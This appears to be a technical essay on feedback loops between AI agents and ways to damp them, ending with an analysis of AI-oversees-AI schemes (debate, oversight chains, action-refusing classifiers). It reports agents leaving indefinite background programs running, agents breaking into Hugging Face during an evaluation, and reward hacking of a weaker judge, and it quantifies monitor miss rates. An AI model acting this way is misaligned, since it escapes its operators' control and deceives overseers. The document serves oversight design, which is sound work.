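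The agents turned the conversation into a project and designed a protocol for coordinating with each other, so the exchange wasn't a pure livelock. Whether this counts as progress depends on whose goals it is judged by, since nobody had asked for a protocol. A monitor that checked only whether the agents were producing something new would have let them continue.

The agents' conversation was arguably less serious than the programs they left running, which could continue after the agents stopped talking. Ash's two background programs had no end, and Flux had set up a job that would check for messages from Ash indefinitely. When the researcher asked Ash what would happen with ten such files instead of one, it listed wasted resources and programs that would be hard to stop. It then offered to build a larger version and left the existing programs running.

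While Flux was confused, Ash correctly identified that Flux was reading its own messages but did nothing about it. Nobody had assigned Ash to monitor Flux, so Ash didn't fail in a duty, but the case shows that an agent can recognise a loop without acting on it.

One loop was unintentional. An owner told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and the agent repeatedly answered the same messages because the instruction did not distinguish answered emails from new ones. The researchers first asked the agent to keep a record of its replies, and eventually restricted it to unread emails. Two agents with the original instruction and each other's addresses could presumably have kept replying to each other, even though neither was told to hold a conversation.

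### The $47,000 loop

Articles about the dangers of AI agents often repeat a story in which two agents talked to each other for eleven days and ran up a bill of $47,000 before anyone noticed. The story is unconfirmed. Accounts disagree on what the two agents were doing, and the weekly costs given ($127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400) add up to only $25,658.

A bill of $47,000 over eleven days is possible. A language model usually processes the whole conversation again before each reply, so every message makes the next one more expensive until the conversation reaches the model's length limit. With a limit of 200,000 tokens and a price of $3 per million tokens, a reply at the limit costs about $0.60. Two agents that together sent one such reply every 12 seconds would reach that total.

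The sum is possible but undocumented, and it is more than 20 times the largest loss in Khan's catalogue. The catalogue doesn't refute the story, because it draws on public bug reports and could easily have missed a private bill of this size. Until somebody produces an invoice or a log, the documented losses are a better guide to what loops have cost.

### Arrangements that reportedly work

Some companies run many agents for hours or days and report good results. These accounts matter because a collection of failures can't show whether the same designs usually succeed.

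In January 2026, Cursor, which makes an AI coding tool, reported that it had first given all its agents equal status and let them coordinate through a shared file. Each agent checked what the others were doing, claimed a task and locked the file while updating it. Agents held the locks too long or failed to release them, and 20 agents slowed to the output of two or three.

Cursor then removed the locks and let an agent's update fail if the file had changed since the agent last read it. This fixed the waiting, but the agents still avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes, so the work went on for long periods without progress. This is close to livelock in distributed computing, except that the agents weren't cancelling each other's work.

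The design that worked gave the agents different roles. *Planners* explored the code and created tasks. *Workers* each completed one task without coordinating with the others. At the end of each cycle, a *judge* decided whether to continue, and if so, the next cycle started afresh. Cursor's agents used this design to write a web browser, producing over a million lines of code in close to a week.

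This arrangement removes most of the feedback loops between agents. Workers don't respond to one another, so they can't argue, and the judge evaluates the state of the project instead of negotiating with the workers. One large loop remains, because the judge's decision starts the next round of planning. Starting each cycle afresh keeps old disputes out of the agents' context, but it may also hide a dispute that keeps recurring.

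Cursor also tried an agent that checked the quality of the workers' output and resolved conflicts between them, but removed it because it caused more delays than it prevented. So at least in this case, less supervision between agents worked better. However, Cursor sells a product built on such agents, and a million lines of code measure activity rather than quality. Cursor also changed several things at once, so it is hard to tell how much the judge contributed.

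Anthropic has reported success with an arrangement that keeps the feedback loop between agents. A *generator* agent builds software, and an *evaluator* agent tests it and sends back what is wrong. Before the generator starts on each part, the two agree on what would count as finished. To test the software, the evaluator opens it in a browser, clicks through it as a user would, and checks it against the agreed criteria.

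Both agents were versions of Claude, as Cash and Claudius were, so a shared model doesn't by itself make supervision useless. The evaluator had two things that Cash mostly lacked: a usable definition of finished work, and a way to check the product directly, such as by clicking a button to see whether it worked, instead of relying on the generator's account.

The evaluator was still too lenient at first. It identified real faults and then found reasons to approve the work anyway, and Anthropic's engineers had to revise its instructions several times before it was strict enough. They thought it easier to make a separate evaluator sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work.

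The improvement was also expensive. In one comparison, agents built a program for designing and playing simple retro video games. A single agent took 20 minutes and $9, but its program's play mode didn't work. The full arrangement, which also had a planner, took six hours and $200 and produced a working play mode. This was only one pair of runs, and the single agent didn't get another $191 for further attempts, so the comparison can't separate the value of the evaluator from that of more time and money.

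## Ways to damp the loop and how well each works

Engineers were damping runaway loops long before language models existed, and most of their methods are easy to add to a pair of agents. However, few have been properly tested on such agents. Nearly all also weaken supervision somewhat, because anything that stops a checker from objecting forever can also block valid objections.

### Limits on rounds, time and money

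A cap on rounds uses ordinary code to count the drafts and end the exchange at a set number, such as five. This stops any livelock or oscillation because neither agent can override the limit. In *Agent Contracts*, Ye and Tan (2026) reviewed eight major agent frameworks and found that all of them offer a limit on rounds and a timeout.

A cap on the number of drafts ends the loop but doesn't improve the last draft. For example, suppose the notice should be 500 words long, the correction strength is 1, and comments arrive one draft late. The first five drafts have 600, 600, 500, 400 and 400 words. With a cap of five, the fifth draft goes out 100 words short, although the third was the right length. Saving every draft and using a word counter to select the best one fixes this, but there is no equivalent counter for qualities like clarity.

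A cap on rounds also does little to stop amplification. If each objection leads to two more in the next round, ten rounds produce 1,023 objections. Only a limit on the total work done by all the agents together prevents this.

#### A budget that travels with the task

Suppose a manager agent has $10 and assigns work to two others. If it tells each that the budget is $10, they can spend $20 between them. If it gives each $4 and keeps $2, the three can't spend more than $10 in total, however often they retry or delegate. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) proves that this limit holds for any tree of agents if each agent's own spending plus its sub-agents' budgets stays within its budget, and retries draw on the same pool. A program can check the division before the first model call.

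Agents that work at the same time can still overspend a shared budget if each reads the remaining balance before the others have recorded their spending. Khan reproduced this mistake, and the agents overspent in all 30 runs. With any of three safer designs, including a counter that only one agent could use at a time, they never overspent. Crashes cause a similar problem, because an agent may stop after paying for a call but before recording it. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) proposes a protocol that also accounts for actions whose outcome is uncertain.

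Most budgets take effect only between calls, because the software can't measure a call's usage until it ends. In one of Ye and Tan's runs, an agent with a budget of 40,000 tokens used 56,000 before the monitor halted it. Khan's alternative reserves a cautious estimate before each call and refuses calls that might exceed the remaining budget. By default it reserves four to six times what the call actually uses, so it may refuse a call that would have fit. The method is also unreliable for reasoning models, which can use hidden tokens that the usual output limit doesn't cover.

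#### What limits cost in practice

Ye and Tan tested limits on a pair much like the writer and the checker. A coder wrote programs for 70 problems, and a reviewer ran them against tests and approved them or asked for a revision. With limits, the pair used 90% fewer tokens (3,461 per problem instead of 34,606) and solved 37 problems instead of 42. With so few problems, the drop of five could be due to chance or could be a real loss.

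Shorter exchanges and reminders of the remaining allowance probably explain most of the 90% token saving. The limited agents were capped at three rounds and saw how much of their allowance remained, while the comparison group was capped at six rounds and had no such reminders. The limited agents made half as many calls, and each call used about a fifth as many tokens. Their formal budget of 50,000 tokens was so far above typical use that it can hardly have mattered.

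If the company releases the last draft when the limit runs out, the writing agent can win every dispute by refusing to revise, and if the company blocks the draft, the checking agent can win by refusing to approve. *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* (2026), a design guide that makes no empirical claims, therefore recommends naming every possible end state in advance and never counting an error as a success. It also requires a person to approve anything irreversible.

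### Detecting that an exchange is stuck

A program can also stop a loop when it detects signs of one. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes a check that turns each tool call and its inputs into a short code, called a hash, and compares it with the hashes of recent actions. This would have caught a writer that ran the same broken spelling tool over and over. It wouldn't flag a word counter that runs on a new draft each time, because each draft changes the hash.

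Such a check easily misses repetition in conversation, because a reworded message has a new hash. *Constitutional Gating and Deterministic Recovery for Multi-Agent LLM Negotiation* (2026) describes "polite loops", in which an agent sends a fluent, relevant message, the other side rejects it, and the agent repeats the same approach in new words. The paper also describes a deadlock in which the other side insists on something the agent isn't allowed to do, such as clicking a link. A checker that demands a billing record would create the same problem for a writer without access to the billing system. More rounds can't resolve this, so the exchange has to go to someone who can open the record or drop the demand.

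### Stopping when the meaning stops changing

A program can catch repetition that has been reworded by comparing the meanings of successive drafts. Shrivastava (2026), in *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops*, tested this on a writer agent and a critic agent that answered questions from supplied passages. A small model turned each draft into an *embedding*, a list of 384 numbers. Texts with similar meanings have embeddings that are close together. The loop stopped when the distance between successive drafts stayed below 0.06 for two rounds in a row, or after six rounds at the latest.

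An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 played both the writer and the critic. It also scored the answers to 60 test questions from 0 to 1, with the correct answers available for comparison.

| Stopping rule | Average rounds | Tokens compared with six rounds | Quality compared with six rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always six rounds | 6.0 | – | – |
| Stop when the critic approves | 6.0 | 0% | 0.000 |
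| Stop when the meaning settles | 3.9 | −38% | −0.004 |
| Always three rounds | 3.0 | −53% | +0.001 |
| Keep the first draft | 1.0 | −86% | +0.030 |
| Full rule, with a judge scoring every round | 2.4 | +129% | −0.004 |

The semantic rule saved tokens without a detectable loss of quality, but a plain cap of three rounds saved more. The first draft had the best average score, though its lead could be due to chance. On this task, revision used tokens without raising the average score, so stopping early helped mainly by reducing the amount of revision. Shrivastava points out that the answers were short and often needed only one draft, so longer texts might benefit more from revision.

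The average of 6.0 rounds in the critic's row means the critic almost never approved a draft before the cap. Without the cap, many of these exchanges might have gone on indefinitely, and any design that ends only when the checker is satisfied runs the same risk.

If a perfect selector had picked the best-scoring draft for each question, quality would have risen by 0.115. Some of that gain is probably not real, since the highest of several noisy scores tends to overstate a draft's quality. Still, the size of the gain suggests that choosing the right draft matters more than choosing when to stop.

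Shrivastava withdraws an earlier claim to have proved that the drafts must converge. The distance between drafts shrank on average, but it shrank in every round in only about 5% of runs. The remaining proof shows that the loop ends within the maximum number of rounds, which follows from the cap alone.

The semantic rule can end a polite loop, but it can't distinguish a good draft from a bad one that has stopped changing. It would also miss drafts that alternate between two meanings, because each draft would differ greatly in meaning from the one before. Comparing each draft with all earlier ones would detect the alternation with little extra computation, although Shrivastava didn't test this.

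### The 4/δ bound and what its guarantee assumes

Dantas, Cordeiro and colleagues (2025), in *The 4/δ Bound*, offer a stronger guarantee for a language model that works with a formal verifier, a program that proves whether code meets its specification. The work has to pass four stages in order:

1. The model writes the code.
2. The code compiles.
3. The model finds statements that stay true on every pass through the program's loops.
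4. A solver completes the proof.

Each attempt passes the current stage with probability δ and otherwise repeats it. A stage takes 1/δ attempts on average, so the four stages take 4/δ. If δ is 0.5, the average is eight attempts, and 99% of runs finish within 17. An engineer could use these figures to set a cap on attempts that rarely cuts off a run that would have succeeded.

The guarantee that the process will finish assumes that δ stays fixed and above zero. Suppose instead that a model produces fewer new ideas as it retries, so that its chance of passing a stage starts at 50% and halves after each failed attempt. The chance never reaches zero, but the model has a 29% probability of never passing that stage. If all four stages follow this pattern, only about 26% of runs ever finish. Repair loops do show this kind of decline, even in Wu and colleagues' normal setting.

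The average δ is also misleading when tasks differ. If δ is 0.9 for half the tasks and 0.1 for the other half, its average is 0.5, but the average number of attempts is 22, not the eight expected if δ were 0.5 for every task. The model also has a corruption rate of zero, because a repair at a later stage can't break what passed at an earlier one.

Dantas and colleagues report that more than 90,000 trials matched the theory and that every one finished. In these trials, a program drew random numbers from the distribution the theorem assumes, without using any language models. The whole set took about a tenth of a second. The trials therefore confirm the arithmetic but don't show how models behave, and Dantas and colleagues leave tests on real models to future work. For a writer and a checker, the bound is at best a rough guide for planning.

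### Waiting, and waiting at random

With *exponential backoff*, an agent waits longer after each failure, typically twice as long. Suppose a legal reviewer and a brand reviewer try to edit the notice at the same moment, and both edits fail. If each waits one minute, then two, then four, they collide every time. *Jitter* makes the waits random, so the retries are less likely to coincide. AWS's *REL05-BP03 Control and limit retry calls* (2022) warns that in large systems, backoff alone leaves clients retrying in clusters.

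Reviewers whose edits collide are less likely to collide again if each waits a random time before retrying. Under a formula that Lumigo (2019) attributes to the Amazon engineer Marc Brooker, with a base of one minute, each reviewer waits a random whole number of minutes between 0 and 2^n before retry n. If an edit takes less than a minute, they collide again only if they pick the same number.

| Retry | Possible waits | Chance of picking the same wait | Chance that all retries so far collided |
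|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 to 2 minutes | 1 in 3 | 1 in 3 |
| 2 | 0 to 4 minutes | 1 in 5 | 1 in 15 |
| 3 | 0 to 8 minutes | 1 in 9 | 1 in 135 |

Programs may need jitter even if they start out of step. Brooker (2015), in *Jitter*, recalls simulations by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which network devices that started out of step became synchronized through their messages, until added randomness broke the pattern. Jitter has long been used in ordinary software, and a 2023 update to Brooker's *Exponential Backoff And Jitter* notes that most of Amazon's software development kits support it. There is also a little evidence that it works with language models. Random waits of a turn or two ended the standstills among Gemini agents at the dining table.

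Brooker (2022) explains in *What is Backoff For?* that backoff relieves a short overload but helps with a long one only if it reduces the total work. It reduces the work when a few clients each wait for one request to finish before sending the next. When many clients send requests independently, it only postpones the work. In Brooker's simulation of that case, backoff had almost no effect on how much retries multiplied the load.

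Doubling the pause after every message works well when two agents are in conversation, because each waits for the other's reply. At one message a minute, they exchange about 720 messages in 12 hours. If the pause starts at one minute and doubles each time, they exchange ten. The livelock continues, but it costs very little and a person has time to notice it.

When many reviewers file reports in parallel, which is the unfavourable case, a limit on retries works better. One such limit is a *token bucket*, which gives each client a small stock of retries that successful requests slowly refill. If ten successes earn one retry, retries can add only about 10% to the load in the long run. Lumigo also reports that Amazon usually retries at only one level of a system, which would cut the 27 queries about the start date to three.

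Waiting can make an oscillation worse. If the checker pauses while the writer keeps drafting, its corrections arrive later, and later corrections have to be weaker to be safe. To avoid this, both agents have to pause together.

### Ignoring small errors

A *dead band* is a range of errors that a monitor ignores. Suppose the checker accepts any length within 30 words of 500. With a correction strength of 1.5 and no delay, the drafts have 600, 450 and 525 words, and the exchange ends when the checker accepts the third. Without the band, the agents would keep exchanging smaller and smaller corrections. But the band doesn't help at a strength of 2, because the drafts alternate between 600 and 400 words, which are both outside it. It also doesn't cancel comments already on their way to the writer.

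*Hysteresis* uses separate thresholds for starting and stopping an action. If a checker blocks a draft when the draft's risk score is above 7 and releases it otherwise, it will repeatedly block and release a draft whose score wanders between 6.9 and 7.1. If it blocks above 7 but releases only below 5, such small fluctuations don't make it switch back and forth.

Both methods come from control engineering, and thermostats use them routinely. The closest test on language models is of VRR-Guard, a fallback rule from Wu and colleagues, which limited the damage from bad repairs but also the gain from good ones. This trade-off is common, since a checker with a dead band lets small errors through. A dead band therefore suits word counts and matters of taste, but not the start date, where an error of one day is serious.

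### A slow model above a fast controller

Two feedback loops can disturb each other if they run at similar speeds. The survey *Large Language Models in the Loop* recommends running them at different speeds. A language model sets goals or limits every few seconds or minutes, and a conventional controller with proven stability acts on them within milliseconds. If a call to the model fails, the controller keeps the previous settings. A safety filter can also correct the model's proposals. In one drone system, the model plans the choreography and an optimisation program adjusts the flight paths before the drones follow them.

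In *event-triggered control*, the software calls the model only when the situation has changed by more than a set amount since the last call, instead of on a fixed schedule. This works like a dead band and also saves money.

The survey argues that the system stays within bounds if errors are limited, but it calls this argument "a design template, not a theorem" because nobody can yet put a reliable limit on a language model's errors. The model's stated confidence doesn't provide that limit, since a model can be just as confident when it is wrong. The survey found almost no stability proofs for loops that include a language model across networks, vehicles and robots. Its classification also suggests that guarantees get weaker the more directly the model controls the fast loop.

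A company can separate the timescales in the same way even though it has no proven controller for prose. Suppose an auditor agent adjusts the checker's instructions. If each round of checking halves the errors in a notice, less than 0.1% of the original error remains after ten rounds. An auditor that acts only between notices therefore sees the final result of the checker's current instructions rather than an unfinished dispute. However, a bad instruction stays in force until the auditor's next review.

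### Limiting the power to stop another agent

Two servers can keep rebooting each other only if a restarted server can reboot its peer. Haxo (2009), in *trigger STONITH for testing purposes*, asked a mailing list how to prevent this "deathmarch". Andrew Beekhof replied that with only two servers, the options were to switch a server off instead of rebooting it, or to stop the cluster software from starting automatically. Otherwise, somebody had to repair the network.

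With three or more servers, a *quorum* solves the problem. If server A loses contact with B and C, those two still form a majority and may reboot A. When A comes back and still can't reach the others, it has only one vote out of three and may not reboot anyone, so the loop gain falls from 1 to 0.

A quorum rule could require two of three AI monitors to agree before they restart a worker. Suppose each monitor wrongly suspects a healthy worker 10% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, at least two will be wrong 2.8% of the time. If they always make the same mistakes, the figure stays at 10%. Monitors built on the same model may share most of their mistakes, especially if they discuss the worker before they vote. The rule also blocks a needed restart when only one monitor spots a real fault.

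#### Random delays and circuit breakers

SUSE's *Preventing a Fence Race in Split Brain (COROSYNC,PACEMAKER)* (2017) deals with two servers that reboot each other at the same time. The remedy is a random delay of up to, for example, 20 seconds, so that one server usually reboots the other before it can act. The delay doesn't favour the healthier server, because without a quorum the cluster can't determine which one should survive. If agents supervising one another used the same method, the faulty agent could equally be the survivor. The delay also doesn't prevent the rebooted server from coming back and rebooting the other.

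A *circuit breaker* blocks further requests for a while after too many failures. The five-second halt in the flash crash worked on the same principle. According to Lumigo, circuit breakers give a failing system a chance to recover, but they make testing harder and can lengthen the recovery. Khan writes that, as a guard against overspending, they react only after the agent has paid for the call that crosses the threshold. While a breaker is blocking requests to a checker, the notices must either wait or go out unchecked.

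#### Erlang's restart limit

Erlang, a programming language that Ericsson developed for telephone exchanges, limits how often a supervisor process can restart worker processes that crash. According to Erlang's *Supervisor Behaviour*, the default limit is one restart in five seconds. If another crash follows within that time, the supervisor shuts down all its workers and then itself. The supervisor above it then either restarts the whole branch or shuts itself down too. A problem that restarts can't fix therefore moves up until it reaches a level that can handle it, or the application ends.

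This is a good model for AI supervision because it treats repeated correction as evidence that correction isn't working. AnomieBOT lacked such a rule when it repaired the same footnote dozens of times. But two details are easy to get wrong:

- The limits multiply across levels. If two levels each allow ten restarts, a faulty worker can restart 100 times before the application stops.
- The time window has to suit the speed of the loop. A limit of ten restarts per second allows ten every second forever. The default window of five seconds would never catch two agents that take a minute to restart each other.

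Erlang's supervisors form a chain, so a worker can't restart its supervisor. This rule has not been tested on language-model agents that supervise one another in a circle, where it would need a higher-level supervisor outside the circle.

### Changing the structure

A designer can also remove the loop by having the checker read each notice once and either release or block it. The exchange then cannot run away, but no agent repairs a blocked notice. If a fifth of first drafts contain a fault and the checker catches them all, a person has to deal with one notice in five.

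Giving agents separate roles removes some feedback loops but not others. In Cursor's design, for example, workers didn't respond to one another. Separate roles can also prevent an agent from approving its own work, which is why *Stop Hand-Holding Your Coding Agent* asks whether the maker is distinct from the checker. The first question on the same checklist is whether feedback changes the next action. If it doesn't, a single scheduled run is enough, and no loop is needed.

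Using a different model as the checker may weaken shared habits, such as the praise Cash and Claudius escalated overnight. The evidence is mixed, since the exchange in Reitich's experiment helped one model and harmed the other.

An external check has the best evidence behind it, mainly from the code loops that stopped once a program passed its tests. But as AnomieBOT's repairs showed, a correct check isn't enough unless it also controls when the loop ends.

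### The mechanisms compared

| Mechanism | Livelock | Oscillation | Amplification | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap on rounds | Ends it | Ends it, perhaps on a bad draft | Limits the rounds, not the work in each | Tested on language-model agents (Ye and Tan; Shrivastava) |
| Shared budget | Ends it | Ends it, perhaps on a bad draft | Ends it | Tested on language-model agents (Khan; Ye and Tan) |
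| Stopping when the meaning settles | Ends polite loops | Misses swings unless it compares older drafts | Little effect | One test on language-model agents (Shrivastava) |
| Backoff with jitter | Ends collisions, slows conversations | Can make it worse by adding delay | Helps only with few agents | Long use in software; small test of random waits on language models |
| Dead band or hysteresis | Ends disputes over trifles | Ends small or shrinking swings | Ignores small triggers | Borrowed from control engineering; one similar rule tested on language models |
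| Separate timescales | Little effect | Keeps two loops from disturbing each other | Slows it | Borrowed from control engineering; used with language models, rarely with proof |
| Quorum | Ends restart loops caused by lost contact | Little effect | Reduces hasty interventions | Borrowed from server clusters |
| Random fencing delay | Prevents simultaneous shutdowns only | No effect | No effect | Borrowed from server clusters |
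| Circuit breaker or restart limit | Ends or pauses it if the time window fits | Ends or pauses it if the time window fits | Ends or pauses it | Borrowed from conventional software |
| Removing the circle | Prevents it | Prevents it | Errors can still grow along a chain | Theory, plus Cursor's report |
| Different models | Uncertain | Uncertain | May weaken shared habits | Mixed results on language models |
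| External check | Ends it once the work passes | Helps if the check is prompt and the loop stops on a pass | Removes false objections | Tested on language-model agents, mostly with code |

### The writer and the checker, redesigned

The company can combine several of these mechanisms in the loop that produces its 500-word notice:

1. A program copies the start date from the billing system into every draft, and neither agent can edit it.
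2. The program counts the words. If the total is outside 470 to 530, it asks the writer for a change equal to the distance from 500.
3. The checker, built on a model that the company has tested with this writer, reads the latest draft while the writer waits. It lists at most five objections.
4. The writer accepts or disputes each objection when it sends its next draft. The checker then marks each one as settled or open, but can't add new ones.
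5. The loop ends when the length is right and no objection is open, after the third draft, or when the shared budget of $2 runs out.
6. If the loop ended with everything settled, a fresh copy of the checker reads the notice once and either releases it or sends it to a person. Otherwise, a person gets the saved draft with the fewest open objections, along with the list.

One notice needs at most three drafts, three reviews and one final reading, or seven model calls. The agents can't repeat the old argument about a source for the start date, because the date comes from the billing system. Another stubborn dispute would reach a person after three drafts instead of continuing for forty messages. If the writer overshoots every requested change in length by half, its three drafts are 600, 450 and 525 words long, and the last is acceptable. The list of objections never grows beyond five.

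Tests on language-model agents provide some support for the budget, the cap and the external check. The dead band and the escalation to a person come mainly from other fields of engineering, and nobody has tested the whole combination. The combination's main weakness is the ban on new objections. If the writer adds a misleading sentence to the third draft, it can be caught only in the final reading, which doesn't allow repairs.

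Before relying on the loop, the company should run it on a few hundred old notices and have people compare the first and final drafts without knowing which is which. If the final drafts are no better, as in Shrivastava's test, the company can drop the exchange and keep the date, the word count and the single reading at the end.

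## What this means for proposals to have AI oversee AI

AI systems now produce more work than people can check, so researchers and companies have proposed several ways for AI to supervise AI. Most of the debate about these proposals concerns whether the supervisor will judge correctly. A separate question is whether the exchange between the AIs will settle. That depends on whether they influence one another in a closed loop, how strong and how delayed the corrections are, what ends the exchange, and what external check constrains it.

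| Proposal | Closed circle | Corrections | What ends the exchange | External check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate before a judge | Between the debaters | One verdict, after the last statement | A limit on statements | Often only the judge's own knowledge |
| Chain in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones | None, unless a later system can influence an earlier one | One at each link | The last link | People at the first link |
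| Monitor that can stop an agent | Yes, if the agent may try again | A refusal or a full stop, immediate or up to an hour late | A shutdown or a limit on refusals | The user's instructions and the record of actions |
| Agents that police one another | Usually | From small fees to expulsion | Often unclear | Depends on who verifies a report |

### Debate before a judge

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed that two AI agents argue before a human judge. Both agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. The judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The proposal rests on the hope that lying is harder than refuting a lie.

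"AI safety via debate" gives an example in which two agents, Alice and Bob, debate where someone should go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob answers that an express service takes only two weeks. Each statement responds to the last, which creates a feedback loop, but a limit on the number of statements ends the debate. An agent also loses if it switches to a new argument, such as proposing Hawaii. Each statement therefore gets at most one reply, whereas a problem report sent to three reviewers can lead to three more reports.

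The limit also restricts which questions a debate can settle. Suppose the agents disagree about how many primes there are in a range of a million numbers. Alice gives totals for the range and for each half. If her overall total is wrong, at least one half must be wrong, and Bob points to it. They keep halving until a single number is left, which the judge can check. This takes about 20 halvings. A debate that stopped after three would leave the judge with 125,000 numbers to check.

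In a debate, the judge stays silent until the end, so no late correction can start an oscillation, but the verdict can still be wrong. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) had two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 debate little-known scientific and technological developments, with three turns each. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before the debate and 57.6% after it. A single AI adviser arguing for one answer didn't help them. Among weaker AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 85% to 90%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85% to 79%, though that drop could be due to chance. Using more AI judges didn't significantly improve the group's accuracy.

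For some tasks, the back-and-forth may be unnecessary. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) asked AI judges to decide whether solutions to programming and logic problems were correct. Removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference, because a single critique provided most of the benefit. For tasks like these, a designer could use just an answer, a critique and a verdict, which would remove the feedback loop with little loss.

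The critique helped with only three of the five pairs of models, those in which the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones. In the other two, the critic was no better, and the judges checked the solutions themselves much less often after receiving a critique. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but a designer who adds a second monitor should test whether the first one still checks the work properly.

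#### The slower loop in training

Irving and colleagues meant debate mainly as a way to train AI, and training creates a second, slower loop. Verdicts change the debaters, who then produce the next debates. Irving and colleagues mentioned in their 2018 paper that this loop could be unstable. Agents might learn to be honest, forget how to defend themselves against dishonesty, and then lose to dishonest opponents.

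In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems, using a weaker Gemini model's verdicts as the reward. When the model only wrote solutions, its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to convince the weaker model rather than to solve the problems. When it also learned to criticize its solutions, accuracy peaked at 74.7% instead of 72.6% and stayed near that peak for much longer. For comparison, training on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

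The training loop needed damping, and the judge stayed fixed throughout. Kenton and colleagues cut the learning rate, which sets the size of each update to the model, to a quarter of its usual value. This lowers the correction strength, in the terms used for the notice. They also limited critiques to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, critiques grew much longer and the critic won almost every time, because the judge favoured long texts. The limit fixed this, but they acknowledge that it can also keep a critic from explaining a subtle fault.

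### Chains in which weaker systems oversee stronger ones

Errors can accumulate even when AI overseers form a chain rather than a loop. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) studies chains in which a trusted system oversees a somewhat stronger one, which then oversees a stronger one still. The paper models each link as a game between an overseer and an opponent that tries to defeat oversight, and rates both with Elo scores, as in chess. An overseer rated 400 points below its opponent wins one game in eleven. The chain succeeds only if the overseer wins at every link, so its chance of success is the product of the chances at each link.

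Suppose the strongest system is 800 points above the first overseer in general ability, the game gives an overseer a 400-point advantage over an equally able opponent, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at the game. The formula then gives the following results.

| Number of links | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of success at each link | 9% | 50% | 76% | 85% |
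| Chance that every link succeeds | 9% | 25% | 33% | 27% |

Adding links to an oversight chain makes each one easier but creates more chances to fail. Four links are best here, but the chain still fails two times out of three.

Engels and colleagues also estimated success rates from games between real language models. For a gap of 400 points in general ability, the estimates ranged from 9.4% for a simulated escape attempt to 51.7% for debate. The debate figure is close to chance, because a judge who guessed would be right about half the time. The games were simple and the models are now old, so the rates are a poor guide to current systems, but the multiplication still applies.

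The risk of failure also accumulates over time. If a company used such a chain for every new model, and each use had a 1% chance of permanent failure, the chance of having avoided failure would fall to about half after 69 uses.

These calculations assume that the links fail independently. Engels and colleagues note that dependence between links could make errors compound or shrink. If the four overseers in the table always failed on the same cases, the chain would succeed 76% of the time instead of 33%, but no overseer would catch the failures in the remaining 24%.

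A chain of AI overseers becomes a loop if a later system can influence an earlier one. This could easily happen by accident, for example if the strongest model writes the reports that people use to judge the first overseer.

### Monitors that can stop an agent

Stopping an agent is the strongest correction a monitor can make, but a stopped agent can't overshoot. A late stop is harmful because it gives the agent more time to cause damage. It can contribute to an oscillation only if something restarts the agent.

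OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, published after the company's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation, sets out its planned response times. Monitors examine the agents' reasoning and actions, and OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. The most serious alerts page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on terminating evaluations automatically if paged staff don't respond quickly.

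If both 30-minute periods ran out, an hour would pass between detection and pause, enough time for an agent that acts every ten seconds to take 360 steps. The automatic shutdown matters more for stability than either time limit, because it ends the exchange even if nobody is awake. However, it will sometimes end legitimate work when the alert is false and nobody is there to dismiss it. These are plans, so there is no record yet of how well they work.

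A monitor that refuses individual actions can form a loop with the agent it oversees. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a classifier that checks a coding agent's riskier actions before they run. If the classifier refuses an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer approach, which the classifier may also refuse. After three refusals in a row, or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and calls in a person, or ends the session if no one is available.

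The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions, but not the agent's explanations. The agent can therefore influence the classifier only through what it does. This prevents a common source of corruption, in which the agent talks the classifier out of a valid objection. Anthropic also found that the classifier did worse on a test of overreaching actions when it could read the agent's explanations and the results of earlier actions.

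### The trade-off between calm and sensitivity

Anthropic's classifier has two stages. A fast filter flags suspicious actions, and a slower stage re-examines those actions. Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' normal use, and misses on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user had authorised. The filter alone refused 8.5% of harmless actions and missed 6.6% of dangerous ones. With both stages, the classifier refused 0.4% of harmless actions and missed 17% of dangerous ones.

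Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions that need checking, and ten of them are dangerous.

| | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions refused | 84 | 4 |
| Dangerous actions missed | 0.7 | 1.7 |
| Share of refusals that are justified | 10% | 68% |
| Harmless actions before 20 false refusals, on average | 235 | 5,000 |

The second stage avoids about 80 false alarms but lets one more dangerous action through, so it is worthwhile only if that action does less harm than roughly 80 false alarms. That is plausible if the worst outcome is a lost draft, but not if it is a deleted customer database.

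The last row shows that with the filter alone, an agent that did nothing wrong would use up its 20 refusals after about 235 actions, and the software would call a person. With both stages, this would take about 5,000 actions.

How the loop behaves after a refusal depends on how often the classifier also refuses the next attempt, which the published rates don't show. If each new attempt has an 8.5% chance of refusal, like any other harmless action checked by the filter, one false alarm rarely leads to another. If new attempts resemble the old one and the chance is 80%, then 64% of false alarms will lead to three refusals in a row. Anthropic reports that the agent usually finds another way, which suggests the chance is much lower than 80%, but it doesn't give a rate.

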